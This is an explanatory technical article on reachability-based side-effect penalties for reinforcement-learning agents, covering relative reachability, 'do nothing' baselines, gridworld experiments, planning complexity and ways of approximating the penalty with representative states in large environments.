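# Approximating reachability-based side-effect penalties in large environments, and defining a "do nothing" baseline

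## What is a reachability-based measure of side effects?

A reachability-based measure of side effects is a formula that measures how much an artificial agent damages its surroundings while carrying out a task. The result rises with every situation that the agent has put out of reach or made slower to reach. The designer subtracts it from the agent's reward, so damage lowers the reward even when nobody thought to forbid it. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) developed a version that later proposals adopted and modified.

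Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, proposed defining a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that its task did not require. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the robot breaks the vase, that is a side effect, because it could have gone around the vase by taking a few more steps. A robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette can't undo what it has done either, but the broken eggs are not a side effect because the task requires them.

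A designer could forbid side effects one by one, such as breaking vases or scratching furniture. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) called such lists laborious and brittle, and wanted a general heuristic instead. Human feedback might also teach an agent to avoid side effects, but Krakovna and colleagues doubted that an agent would learn general caution this way, since the result depends on how varied the feedback is. Still, slides for a talk by Krakovna on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit she co-founded, raise the question of whether measuring side effects is useful at all if people can train agents to avoid them.

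Reachability-based measures count possibilities rather than breakages or repair bills because people will want other things from the same environment later, as Krakovna explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A broken vase matters because somebody may want to put flowers in it. It would not matter if the room vanished as soon as the robot had crossed it.

### Reward and penalty

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. In each state the agent takes an *action*, such as stepping left, and the environment moves to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every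 state.

After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number r. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. The *value function* of a policy gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state if it follows that policy.

A side-effect penalty changes the reward at each time step to

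r − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

The *baseline state* is the state that the actual state is compared with. For now, it can be the state that would exist had the agent done nothing. The *deviation measure* d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the weight β scales that number to give the penalty. The agent incurs this penalty at every time step for as long as the difference lasts.

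Breaking a vase and breaking an egg both raise the measure d. The robot's choice and the cook's differ because the penalty is subtracted from the reward. The robot loses very little reward by going around the vase, so even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile, whereas the cook cannot earn its reward without breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a hard rule because a rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however large the reward.

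### From reachability to relative reachability

*Reachability* expresses how surely and how soon an agent acting as well as possible can get from one state to another. For states x and y,

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps that a policy takes to get from x to y, E stands for the expected value, and γ_r is a discount factor for reachability alone. If the agent can get to y in exactly three steps and γ_r is 0.9, then R(x; y) is 0.9³, about 0.73. If its best attempt succeeds after one step half of the time and otherwise fails for ever, R(x; y) is 0.45. A state that the agent can never reach scores 0, and the state it already occupies scores 1.

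Setting γ_r to 1 removes the discounting, so R becomes the highest probability of ever reaching y. In a deterministic environment, R is then either 0 or 1. The choice of γ_r affects the penalty for damage that the agent can repair. Suppose the robot could glue the vase together in ten steps. Without discounting, a state with an intact vase stays fully reachable, so breaking the vase incurs no penalty. With γ_r at 0.99, the reachability of the repaired room is about 0.90, so the robot incurs a penalty for the delay.

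Reachability is itself a value function. It equals the value of the best policy for an agent that earns a reward of 1 on arriving at y and nothing otherwise. For that reason the standard recursive equation of reinforcement learning applies to it: for any x other than y,

R(x; y) = γ_r · max over actions of E[R(x′; y)]

where x′ is the state that follows x. Anyone who knows how the environment responds to each action can start from R(y; y) = 1 and work backwards.

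The simplest penalty built on this function is *unreachability*, 1 − R(actual state; baseline state). The penalty is larger the harder it is for the agent to get from the actual state to the baseline state, which is how things would have been without the agent. It is 0 if the agent can get there immediately and 1 if it never can.

But the penalty is also capped at 1, and it reaches that maximum as soon as the agent does one thing it cannot undo, because the baseline state is then unreachable. The agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. Krakovna called this the "what the hell effect", and it matters most when the task itself requires something irreversible. For example, an agent that has to break eggs to cook has no reason to avoid breaking dishes afterwards.

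*Relative reachability* removes the ceiling by looking at every state instead of only the baseline state. For each state s, it compares how reachable s is from the actual state with how reachable s would have been from the baseline state, and it averages the losses:

d = average over all s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The 2018 version summed the losses. The March 2019 revision divides that sum by the number of states, which keeps d between 0 and 1. The "max" means that only losses count. If the agent makes some states easier to reach than they would have been, this does not offset the states it has cut off.

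Krakovna and colleagues worked through small models of the two opening cases, and their results carry over to the averaged formula. The vase model has four states. Walking through the vase makes three of them permanently unreachable, so d is 3/4 without discounting. Going round keeps all four reachable but takes one extra move, which lowers the total reward by m. The omelette model has two states, eggs whole and eggs cooked, and cooking makes the first unreachable, so d is 1/2. Let g be the reward for finishing the task, and suppose the penalty is applied once, on arrival. The carrier then goes round whenever 3/4·β exceeds m, and the cook cooks whenever g exceeds 1/2·β. If m is 1 and g is 50, any β between about 1.3 and 100 produces the right behaviour in both models.

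That is a wide margin, but it depends on the sizes of the rewards and penalties. If the reward for the omelette is less than half of β, the cook does not make it. If the carrier would lose more reward by taking the detour than the penalty takes away, the carrier breaks the vase. The formula approximates "unnecessary" side effects as those whose penalty exceeds the reward gained by causing them, and the designer has to choose the size of the penalty.

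### A room full of vases

A larger example shows how the penalty grows. A room has n vases, each either intact or permanently broken. If we ignore the agent's position, a state is a list of which vases are intact, so there are 2ⁿ states. The baseline is the room with every vase intact, and we leave out discounting.

From the baseline, the agent can reach all 2ⁿ states, since it can break any combination of vases. Once it breaks one, it can never again reach the states in which that vase is whole. Those are half of all states, so the penalty is 1/2. Each further breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The figures for a room with three vases are as follows.

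| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 | 1/8 |

In general, breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, regardless of the room's size. Adding the agent's position back to the state would not change the penalty as long as the agent can walk freely, because each combination of broken and intact vases would then be paired with the same number of positions.

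The penalty therefore accumulates, as Krakovna and colleagues required, whereas the unreachability penalty does not. But each further vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds less than a thousandth of the maximum. With β at 10 and a penalty of 1 per move, the first vase adds 5 for every time step and the fourth adds only 0.625, less than the penalty for a single move. The "what the hell effect" therefore remains, but it sets in gradually. It is also odd that one broken vase in a room of a thousand already incurs half the maximum penalty. Both results arise because the measure counts states, which multiply with every new object, where a person would count vases.

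A room with two vases also shows the effect of the "max". Suppose vase A would have broken without the agent, and the agent saves A but breaks B. The agent could have reached "only A broken" and "both broken" from the baseline. It can reach "only B broken" and "both broken" from the actual state. It has lost access to one of the four possible states, so the penalty is 1/4. Saving A made "only B broken" reachable, but the max prevents that gain from reducing the penalty.

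Treating all states equally is also a problem, because people care about some states more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state a weight, perhaps one learned from human feedback. On AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure that ignores human values altogether is probably not going to be useful. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but it could matter a good deal if the water is of some special kind, and deciding which case applies requires knowing what people want. She did not consider this a fatal objection, since a designer can build preferences into the weights or into the way the system describes states. But it does weaken the hope that a penalty could spare designers the work of finding out what people value.

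### The Box world

DeepMind's researchers tested these measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds laid out like a chessboard. The gridworld most relevant to side effects comes from Leike and colleagues, who published it before relative reachability existed. In it, an agent can move left, right, up or down. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. A box stands in the way. The agent can push the box by walking into it if the cell behind the box is free, but it can never pull the box.

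On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for ever. On a route two moves longer, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still get the box out. The agent sees a reward of 45 for the short route and 43 for the long one. Leike and colleagues gave the environment a *performance function*, a score that reflects what the designer really wants and that the agent never observes. It deducts 10 for a box in a corner, so the short route scores 35 and the long one still scores 43.

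Agents without a side-effect penalty take the short route. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* reported this for A2C and Rainbow, two leading deep-learning agents of 2017. Leike and colleagues had expected it because neither agent had any mechanism for avoiding side effects. Much newer systems do little better. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) described the grid in text to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, without mentioning safety. Under a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently, their median hidden scores were 38 and 35. After they reflected on the visible reward over several rounds, both scored 35. They found the detour once Gallego added a warning signal that marked dangerous steps. The problem is the reward, which gives an agent two points for ruining the box's position, and a more capable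 agent collects those points more reliably.

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties on an agent that uses tabular Q-learning, a basic method that stores a value for every state-action pair in a table and updates it from experience. In the 2019 revision, they averaged results over 20 independent training runs with different random seeds and chose the penalty weight β by grid search, trying a fixed list of values and keeping the best. They combined several deviation measures with several baselines. The measures included unreachability, relative reachability, and attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could still do on various reward functions.

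On the Box world, the agent left the box in the corner when penalized with unreachability and avoided the corner when penalized with relative reachability, whichever baseline was used. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a 2019 summary of the experiments, attributes unreachability's failure to the deviation measure and says that no choice of baseline can fix it.

Whichever way the agent pushes the box, it cannot afterwards return both the box and itself to their starting cells. If it pushes the box to the right, it can later push it back, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives either push the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter route. The relative reachability penalty depends on how much each push reduces the reachability of other states. It is larger for a push into the corner, because that rules out every state in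 which the box is anywhere else, while a box pushed to the right can still be moved. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that one could call the blocked return an artefact of this particular grid, but she thought it instructive because it shows degrees of irreversibility. A box against a wall has lost some of its freedom of movement, and a box in a corner has lost all of it.

The 2018 edition also tried a plain distance penalty, the sum of the differences in the coordinates of the agent and the box, but it failed too. A box one cell below its starting point is as far from it as a box one cell to the right. To remove the penalty by putting the box back, the agent would first need four moves to get around it, and it can reach the goal in four moves. Krakovna and colleagues expected the distance penalty to succeed if the goal were much further away, so this particular failure is partly due to the layout.

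Relative reachability, in its summed form, gave the optimal score of 43 for every β between 0.05 and 2, so its success did not depend on a precise choice of β. The result for "every baseline" is narrower than it sounds, because nothing in the Box world moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state and the state after doing nothing are the same. Telling those two baselines apart requires worlds that change by themselves, and the same experiments included some, with objects moving on a conveyor belt. The search for β also relied on being able to ruin the same room repeatedly without real harm, which is possible only in a simulation.

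### The obstacles of 2018

In these first experiments, the researchers computed the penalties with full knowledge of the environment. When Krakovna presented the work to a wider audience in June 2018, she wrote that the definition was "not very tractable in realistic environments" and named three obstacles.

The formula needs a term for each state, and there are too many states. In the room of vases, thirty vases are enough to make more than a billion states.

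The agent also does not know all the states when training begins, and it cannot be penalized for making a state unreachable if it has never encountered that state. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that side effects would therefore still happen during training. A robot learning in a real room, for example, may break the vase before the penalty can prevent it.

The default outcome can also be hard to define and to simulate. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, so someone has to decide what "doing nothing" means and then work out what would have happened. In a gridworld, the designer can add a *no-op*, an action meant to have the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Krakovna noted that such actions "are not always available or meaningful".

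Krakovna suggested that a set of representative states might stand in for the full set, much as researchers already approximated empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. She said only that defining the default outcome needed a more precise notion of inaction. Progress over the next few years was slow. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a far more complex test environment for side effects, concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility both needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing state spaces. In 2021 Krakovna still said on the AXRP podcast that in the real world "doing nothing is not so well defined".

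## Why can the exact penalty not be computed in a large environment?

Four obstacles can prevent relative reachability from being computed exactly. The first two, which Krakovna named in 2018, are the large number of states and the agent's ignorance of many of them. The other two are that even the reachability of one state from another may be hard to compute, and that in some environments no state ever occurs twice. A method that solves one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

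### The size of the table

The simplest way to store reachabilities is a table with one row and one column for each state. In the room of vases, n vases give 2ⁿ states, so the table has 4ⁿ entries and each extra vase quadruples its size. The figures below exclude the robot's position and use four bytes per entry.

| Vases | States | Pairs of states | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 256 bytes |
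| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 4.2 megabytes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 terabytes |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 1.2 quintillion | 4.6 exabytes |

A large server can store 4.4 terabytes. But if the robot can stand in any of 25 cells, there are 25 times as many states and 625 times as many pairs, and the table for twenty vases grows to 2.7 petabytes. Compression doesn't help much. Without discounting, each entry in a deterministic world is either 0 or 1 and fits into a single bit, which makes the table 32 times smaller but only leaves room for two more vases. The exact method ran out of memory on Soko-coin-3, a box-pushing gridworld, and the levels of SafeLife are much larger.

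Reading the table takes time too. At every time step, the formula takes the difference between the baseline state's row and the actual state's row, entry by entry. With twenty vases, that is about a million subtractions per step, or about a trillion over a training run of a million steps.

Checking reachability in the room of vases does not require a table, because the agent can reach a state exactly when every vase that is broken now is also broken in that state. This rule works only because the vases do not affect one another. Where one object blocks or supports another, checking whether a state is reachable requires searching for a route to it.

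### The difficulty of a single entry

Instead of using the table, the designer could compute each reachability when it is needed. Deciding whether an agent can get from one state to another is a planning problem. Bylander (1994) studied how hard such problems are when variables describe the world, in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. STRIPS was an early planning system from the Stanford Research Institute. In its simplest form, a world consists of n conditions that are each true or false, such as "vase 3 is intact". An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can have any effect, and postconditions, which it makes true or false.

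Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan leads from a given state to a given goal is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ), however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Researchers generally assume that no fast algorithm exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it.

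An ordinary search finds a route in time proportional to the length of the full list of states and the moves between them. That list can be far longer than the description of the environment. For example, twenty true-or-false conditions fit on half a page but describe about a million states.

The memory bound comes from repeatedly halving the plan length. A plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from x to y, the algorithm tries every possible halfway state, checking whether a plan half as long leads there from x and another leads from there to y. It splits those checks in the same way until only single actions are left. With twenty conditions, it stores only about twenty states at once, but it may try a million halfway states at each of twenty levels.

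Bylander showed that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by encoding a computer as a planning problem. The conditions record the symbol in each memory cell, which cell the computer is reading and its internal state. The actions carry out the steps of the program, and the goal is reachable exactly when the program accepts its input. Anyone who could answer all such reachability questions quickly could therefore also quickly predict the result of any computation that fits in a modest amount of memory, even one that runs for an exponentially long time.

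The goals in Bylander's planning problem may leave some conditions unspecified, whereas a reachability entry concerns one complete state. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) builds on Bylander's result and defines planning as getting from one complete state to another.

Planning is this hard even when actions are simple. Bylander proved this for actions with only two preconditions and two postconditions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) proves the same for actions with one postcondition and at most two preconditions, a case Bylander had expected to be easier. One such action is flipping a switch that works only when two other switches are in the right position. But Bylander found planning easy when actions have no preconditions, as with breaking vases.

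These are worst-case results. Under the usual assumption, they rule out a fast method that is right in every describable world, but a designer needs a method that is nearly right in one particular world. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that many planning programs work well in practice despite the theorem. It reports Bylander's explanation that successful planners exploit the peculiarities of their domain. Bylander also referred to his own finding that most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about their distribution.

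The penalty also tolerates more error than the planning problem does. It is an average, so errors in a few entries hardly change it. Discounting also reduces the effect of distant states. With γ_r at 0.99, a state a thousand steps away has a reachability of about 0.00004, so a search can ignore plans of that length.

Planners' practical success only partly carries over to detecting irreversible damage, which requires showing that there is no way back to an earlier state. A planner can show that a state is reachable by finding one route to it, but has to rule out every route to show that it is unreachable. If the search stops before then, it cannot distinguish a vase that nobody can repair from one whose repair is hard to work out.

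### States the agent has not discovered

So far we have assumed that somebody knows how the environment works, but a learning agent has to find this out. In the 2019 revision of their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues had the agent build the reachability table from its own experience.

1. At the start, every state has a reachability of 1 from itself and 0 from every other state.
2. The agent takes an action and observes that state s has turned into state s′.
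3. The program then looks at every state x from which s is already known to be reachable and every state y already known to be reachable from s′. The new transition links them into a route from x to y. If this route is shorter than the best one known so far, the program updates the entry.

Step 3 is a shortest-path update. In terms of reachability, it replaces R(x; y) with the larger of its old value and R(x; s) · γ_r · R(s′; y).

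A robot is in a corridor with three cells, A, B and C, and γ_r is 0.9. When it walks from A to B, R(A; B) becomes 0.9. When it then walks on to C, R(B; C) becomes 0.9, and R(A; C) becomes 0.81 because the robot can get from A to C through B, although it has never planned that trip. R(C; A) is still 0 because the robot could turn round but has not yet done so.

The penalty treats an unexplored step as irreversible until the agent has found a way back. Suppose the baseline state is the robot standing in A, and the penalty is averaged over the three states discovered so far. When the robot first arrives in C, the reachability of A has dropped by 1 and that of B by 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. If the robot then walks back to A, the table fills up and R(C; A) rises to 0.81. The next time the robot stands in C, the penalty is only about 0.06, although the corridor has not changed.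 With a large β, the high initial penalty could discourage the exploration that would correct it.

The penalty can also be too small if the robot hasn't discovered some of the states it would cut off. Suppose a door locks permanently when the robot shuts it, and there is no discounting. If the robot knows only the states "door open" and "door shut", shutting the door makes one of two known states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. If it first explores the room behind the door and discovers eight more states, shutting the door cuts off nine of ten known states, so the penalty is 0.9. Until the robot explores the room, the states inside have a reachability of 0 from both the baseline and the actual state, so they add nothing to the penalty, whatever the room contains.

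Q-learning normally relies on a given transition always earning the same reward. Here the reward includes a penalty that changes as the table fills up, so values learned under the old penalty become outdated. In a small deterministic world, the penalty eventually stops changing, because the table's entries can only rise and are final once the agent has tried every transition. In a large world, the agent sees only a fraction of the states, and the table may never stop changing. The updates also take a lot of computation, because a single new transition can connect many states to many others.

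The shortest-path update also assumes a deterministic world. Once the program has seen s turn into s′, it treats that step as always repeatable. Suppose gluing a vase works one time in ten and otherwise ruins the vase for good. Without discounting, the reachability of the intact vase is 0.1, but after one lucky repair the table lists it as 1, and breaking the vase then appears harmless. Correcting this would require estimating how often each action leads to each outcome, which takes many observations of the same transition. Even with the shortest-path update, the researchers used a perfect model of the environment to determine what would follow from inaction, so the agent didn't learn everything for itself.

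### Worlds in which no state recurs

A table of experience is useful only if the agent returns to states it has seen before. A robot with a camera almost never does, because the light changes slightly or the robot stops a millimetre further to the left. As an extreme case, AXRP interviewer Daniel Filan noted that no agent could return to a state if that meant putting every air molecule back in its old position.

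If we apply the shortest-path update to such a robot, its recorded states form a chain in which each state leads to the next and none leads back. With the starting state as the baseline and no discounting, nine of the ten known states are unreachable after nine steps, so the penalty is 0.9 whether the robot has smashed the furniture or only rolled nine centimetres across the carpet.

For large state spaces, Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that also gives credit for getting close to a state. Let δ(x; y) be some measure of the distance between two states. *Similarity-based reachability* is

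R_δ(x; y) = max over policies of Σ (1 − γ_r) · γ_r^t · E[exp(−δ(x_t; y))]

where x_t is the state that the agent is in t steps after leaving x, and the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The term exp(−δ) is 1 when the two states are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart: it is 0.90 at a distance of 0.1, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3. The factor (1 − γ_r) keeps the total between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot needs ten steps to put a vase back to within a distance of 0.1 of its old position, and γ_r is 0.99. If the vase stays there, the steps from then on contribute 0.99¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 0.82. The exact reachability would be 0, since the vase is never precisely where it was.

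Krakovna and colleagues showed that this definition includes the exact one as a special case. If δ is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others, the agent earns nothing until it arrives in y after N steps, and the remaining terms add up to γ_r^N. But their proof assumes that the agent can stay in y once it arrives. For example, a dish on a moving conveyor belt might be at the middle for only one step. If the agent can reach that state in three steps, the exact reachability is 0.97 and the similarity-based value is about 0.01. So in an environment that changes on its own, the two definitions can differ greatly even with this strict distance.

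The harder problem is choosing δ. For a robot with a camera, an obvious candidate is the share of pixels that differ between two images. Suppose a vase fills 1% of the image. After the vase breaks, the intact room still has a reachability of about exp(−0.01), or 0.99, because the broken room looks almost the same. A burnt-out lamp that changes 80% of the pixels would lower reachability to 0.45, so the penalty would be far larger for the lamp than for the vase. Multiplying all distances by 100 makes the penalty for the vase substantial, since reachability falls to exp(−1), or 0.37, but camera noise in 1% of the pixels then incurs the same penalty.

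*All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) builds a side-effect penalty directly on the distance between states and analyses how sensitive an agent's behaviour is to the choice of penalty. On AXRP, Krakovna advised describing states as coarsely as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to people. If somebody prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, but it can leave out the positions of molecules. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features by itself, and that designers could then define the penalty over those features, but she had not tried this.

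Even with a good δ, the average is undefined because a continuous world has infinitely many states. The designer also has to decide which states to include and how much weight to give each.

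## Which states could represent all the others?

Krakovna and colleagues suggested that the agent compute the penalty over a small set of *representative states* that it knows. For example, it could learn a separate policy for reaching each of them. Their suggestion leaves open which states to choose, and the choice greatly affects the penalty.

Let s₁ to s_m be the chosen states. The estimated penalty is

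d̂ = (1/m) · Σ max(R(baseline; sᵢ) − R(actual; sᵢ), 0)

where the sum runs over i = 1 to m. With 100 representative states, the program needs 200 reachabilities at each time step, however large the environment is. In a room with thirty vases, the exact formula needs more than two billion. But each reachability is still as hard to compute as before, so the estimate only solves the problem of the number of states.

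### The error of a random sample

If a program draws the m states uniformly at random, the expected value of each term equals d, the true penalty, so the estimate is right on average.

Without discounting, each term in a deterministic world is either 0 or 1, so the estimate works like an opinion poll, with a standard error of √(d(1 − d)/m). If the true penalty d is 1/2, the standard error is about 0.16 with m = 10 sampled states and 0.05 with m = 100. A sample of 100 states is about as accurate for an environment with a billion states as for one with a million. With discounting, terms can also lie between 0 and 1, which can only make the error smaller for the same d.

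An error of this size is often harmless. When the robot breaks the first vase, a sample of 100 states gives a penalty between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95% of the time. In the small vase and omelette models, β could vary by a factor of 75 without changing what the agent did, which leaves ample room for an error of a fifth in the penalty.

The estimate is much worse for damage that cuts off only a few states. If an action cuts off a share p of all states, a sample of m states misses the damage entirely with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. When p is 1%, this probability is 37% with 100 sampled states and 5% with 300.

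In the room of vases, breaking any vase after the first few falls into this category, because each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The figures below are for a room with thirty vases and a sample of 100 states.

| Vases already broken | Sampled states still reachable, on average | True penalty for the next vase | Chance that the next vase adds nothing to the estimate |
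|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.016 | 21% |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 95% |

After seven vases are broken, fewer than one sampled state is expected to remain reachable, so breaking the eighth usually adds nothing to the estimated penalty. The exact formula also adds very little for the eighth vase, but the designer can compensate by raising β. With β at 1,000, breaking the eighth vase adds almost 4 to the exact penalty at every time step. Raising β has no effect when the estimate adds 0.

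A different set of states avoids the problem. For each vase, the designer can choose the state in which only that vase is intact. The robot can reach this state if and only if that vase is still intact. Thirty such states are enough for thirty vases, and each breakage adds 1/30 to the penalty, whether it is the first or the last. The penalty is therefore proportional to the number of broken vases, unlike the penalty from the exact formula. But it is a different measure from relative reachability, not an estimate of it, and the designer could construct it only by knowing that the room contains vases and that they matter.

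### Finding states to choose from

To sample uniformly, a program needs a list of states or some other way to produce valid ones. In the room of vases, it can toss a coin for each vase. This doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because a random array of pixels is not a picture of any room. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm that stacks blocks, where sampling states would mean generating photo-realistic images.

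Random descriptions of objects and positions are not much better, since many are physically impossible, such as a vase hanging in mid-air. The robot can't reach an impossible state from the baseline or the actual state, so that state always adds 0 to the penalty. If only one random description in a hundred is possible, a sample of 100 contains about one useful state, and the average penalty is about a hundred times too small.

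Eysenbach and colleagues took their states from a *replay buffer*, a store of what the agent has observed so far. Every state in it is certainly possible, but the sample depends on how the agent has behaved. If a robot has walked around the room for an hour without touching anything, all the stored states show every vase intact. When the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach any of them, so the estimated penalty jumps to 1 and further breakages add nothing, which brings back the full "what the hell effect". If instead the robot usually smashes everything early on, most stored states show a ruined room, and breaking a vase adds very little to the penalty.

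Programs for robot navigation often reduce this bias through *farthest-point sampling*. They start with one visited state and repeatedly add the visited state farthest from those already chosen. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) instead places its landmarks on a regular grid, whether or not the agent has been there. A grid is practical for positions on a floor, which have two coordinates, but with thirty vases, even a grid with only two points per vase has about a billion points.

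Another option is to store only states that differ enough from one another. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) does this to encourage exploration. At each step, a neural network compares the agent's current view with the stored views and estimates whether they are within a certain number of steps of each other. If the current view is far enough from the stored ones, the agent earns a bonus and the program stores the view. In a simulated maze with no other reward, agents trained this way covered at least four times as much ground as agents trained with ICM, a leading method that rewards surprise.

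The network learns from pairs of views in the agent's own experience to treat two views as near if they occurred close together in time, in either order. This suits exploration, because an agent can't collect bonuses by switching television channels when each new picture is only one step from the last. But breaking a vase also takes only one step, so the network treats the intact and damaged rooms as near, although the agent can't undo the damage. The program may therefore never store the damaged room. If it stores only views of the intact room, the penalty again reaches 1 when the first vase breaks and stays there.

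The memory also loses old views. Once it is full, each new view replaces a random stored one, and the program clears the whole memory at the end of every episode. A designer could keep the memory between episodes, but a given view in a 100-place memory would survive 200 replacements only about 13% of the time, so the robot would probably still lose its record of how the room looked before it started.

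### Landmarks joined in a graph

Eysenbach and colleagues also had to find out which stored states an agent can reach from which others. They trained a network to predict the number of steps from one state to another, and built a graph with an arrow from the first state to the second if the prediction was below a maximum. A shortest-path program then combined these short links into long routes. In simulated houses that the agent had not seen during training, they used 1,000 random observations per house as the graph's states. The agent reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away, compared with less than 20% without the graph.

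In a deterministic world, a designer could convert a route of N steps into a reachability of γ_r^N. The graph's edges are directed, so it can represent a vase as easy to break but impossible to repair. The computation is also manageable with 1,000 landmarks, because the program makes a million predictions and then finds all the shortest paths in about a billion simple operations. After that, connecting a new state to the graph takes only a few thousand predictions.

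The danger is that the network will wrongly predict that two distant states are close, because the path search will then use the false link between them. Eysenbach and colleagues called such a link a "wormhole". Suppose half of the 1,000 landmarks show a vase intact and the other half show it broken. There are 250,000 possible links from a broken vase to an intact one, all of them false. If the network gets one in ten thousand wrong, the graph contains 25 impossible repairs. If the robot can walk freely between the landmarks on each side, one false link makes every intact state look reachable, and the penalty for breaking the vase almost disappears.

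To reduce such errors, Eysenbach and colleagues combined the predictions of several networks, which raised the success rate by 10 to 20% for goals at least ten steps away. A false link is easier to notice in navigation than in a penalty, because a robot that follows one fails to arrive. If the graph used for a penalty contains an impossible repair for a broken vase, the robot may break the vase and never attempt the repair that would expose the error.

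To choose landmarks for navigation, Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to place states in a space where straight-line distance represents the number of steps between them. Each recorded state joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one, and the cluster centres become the landmarks. For a simulated four-legged robot in a giant maze, the method reduced a million recorded states to 978 landmarks.

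With the same number of landmarks, this even spacing performed better than farthest-point sampling or k-means++, a standard clustering method, on every task in the comparison. More landmarks did not always help. On a harder data set from the giant maze, Baek and colleagues measured scores of 80.7 with 12,901 landmarks, 88.3 with 1,966 and 68.5 with 375.

For a side-effect penalty, though, their straight-line distance has a serious flaw because it is the same in both directions. Breaking a vase takes one step and unbreaking it is impossible, but the network has to represent both with a single number. If that number is small, the intact and broken rooms end up in the same cluster and the penalty misses the damage.

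In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to irreversible damage. Some of their mazes contain holes that teleport the agent to a random exit, and from some exits it can never reach its goal. They trained a model to predict the next five steps from each recorded state, and placed landmarks among the states where the prediction was most uncertain. The agent reached its goal in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 69.4% when the landmarks were chosen at random from the recorded states.

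This suggests placing representative states at points where something can go wrong, such as beside a vase. But the model can identify those points only if the recorded data include some accidents. The links mattered more than the landmarks in this experiment. The success rate fell to 44.3% when Bae and colleagues replaced their method of scoring links with an earlier one.

These results are only indirect evidence about penalties, because detecting damage requires different landmarks from navigation. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) both pick the agent's next target from a shortest path to its goal. A penalty also has to include places that no useful route passes through, since the agent might cut those off. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement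 Learning* (2026) found that, in a test on maze layouts, a waypoint chosen uniformly from 32 candidates lay on a suitable path to the goal only 8.3% of the time. This is a poor result for navigation, but it doesn't show that uniform sampling is bad at detecting damage.

No published experiment seems to compare rules for selecting the representative states in a side-effect penalty. The comparison would take little compute in a small gridworld, where a program can calculate the exact penalty and measure how far each rule's approximation is from it.

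### Grouping states that behave alike

*Bisimulation* puts two states in the same group if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. One state can then represent its whole group when calculating future rewards.

Suppose thirty vases are interchangeable, the reward depends only on how many are intact, and the agent's only action is to break another one. States with the same number of intact vases then form one group, so there are 31 groups instead of about a billion states. If the designer averages the loss of reachability over the groups, each broken vase adds 1/31 to the penalty.

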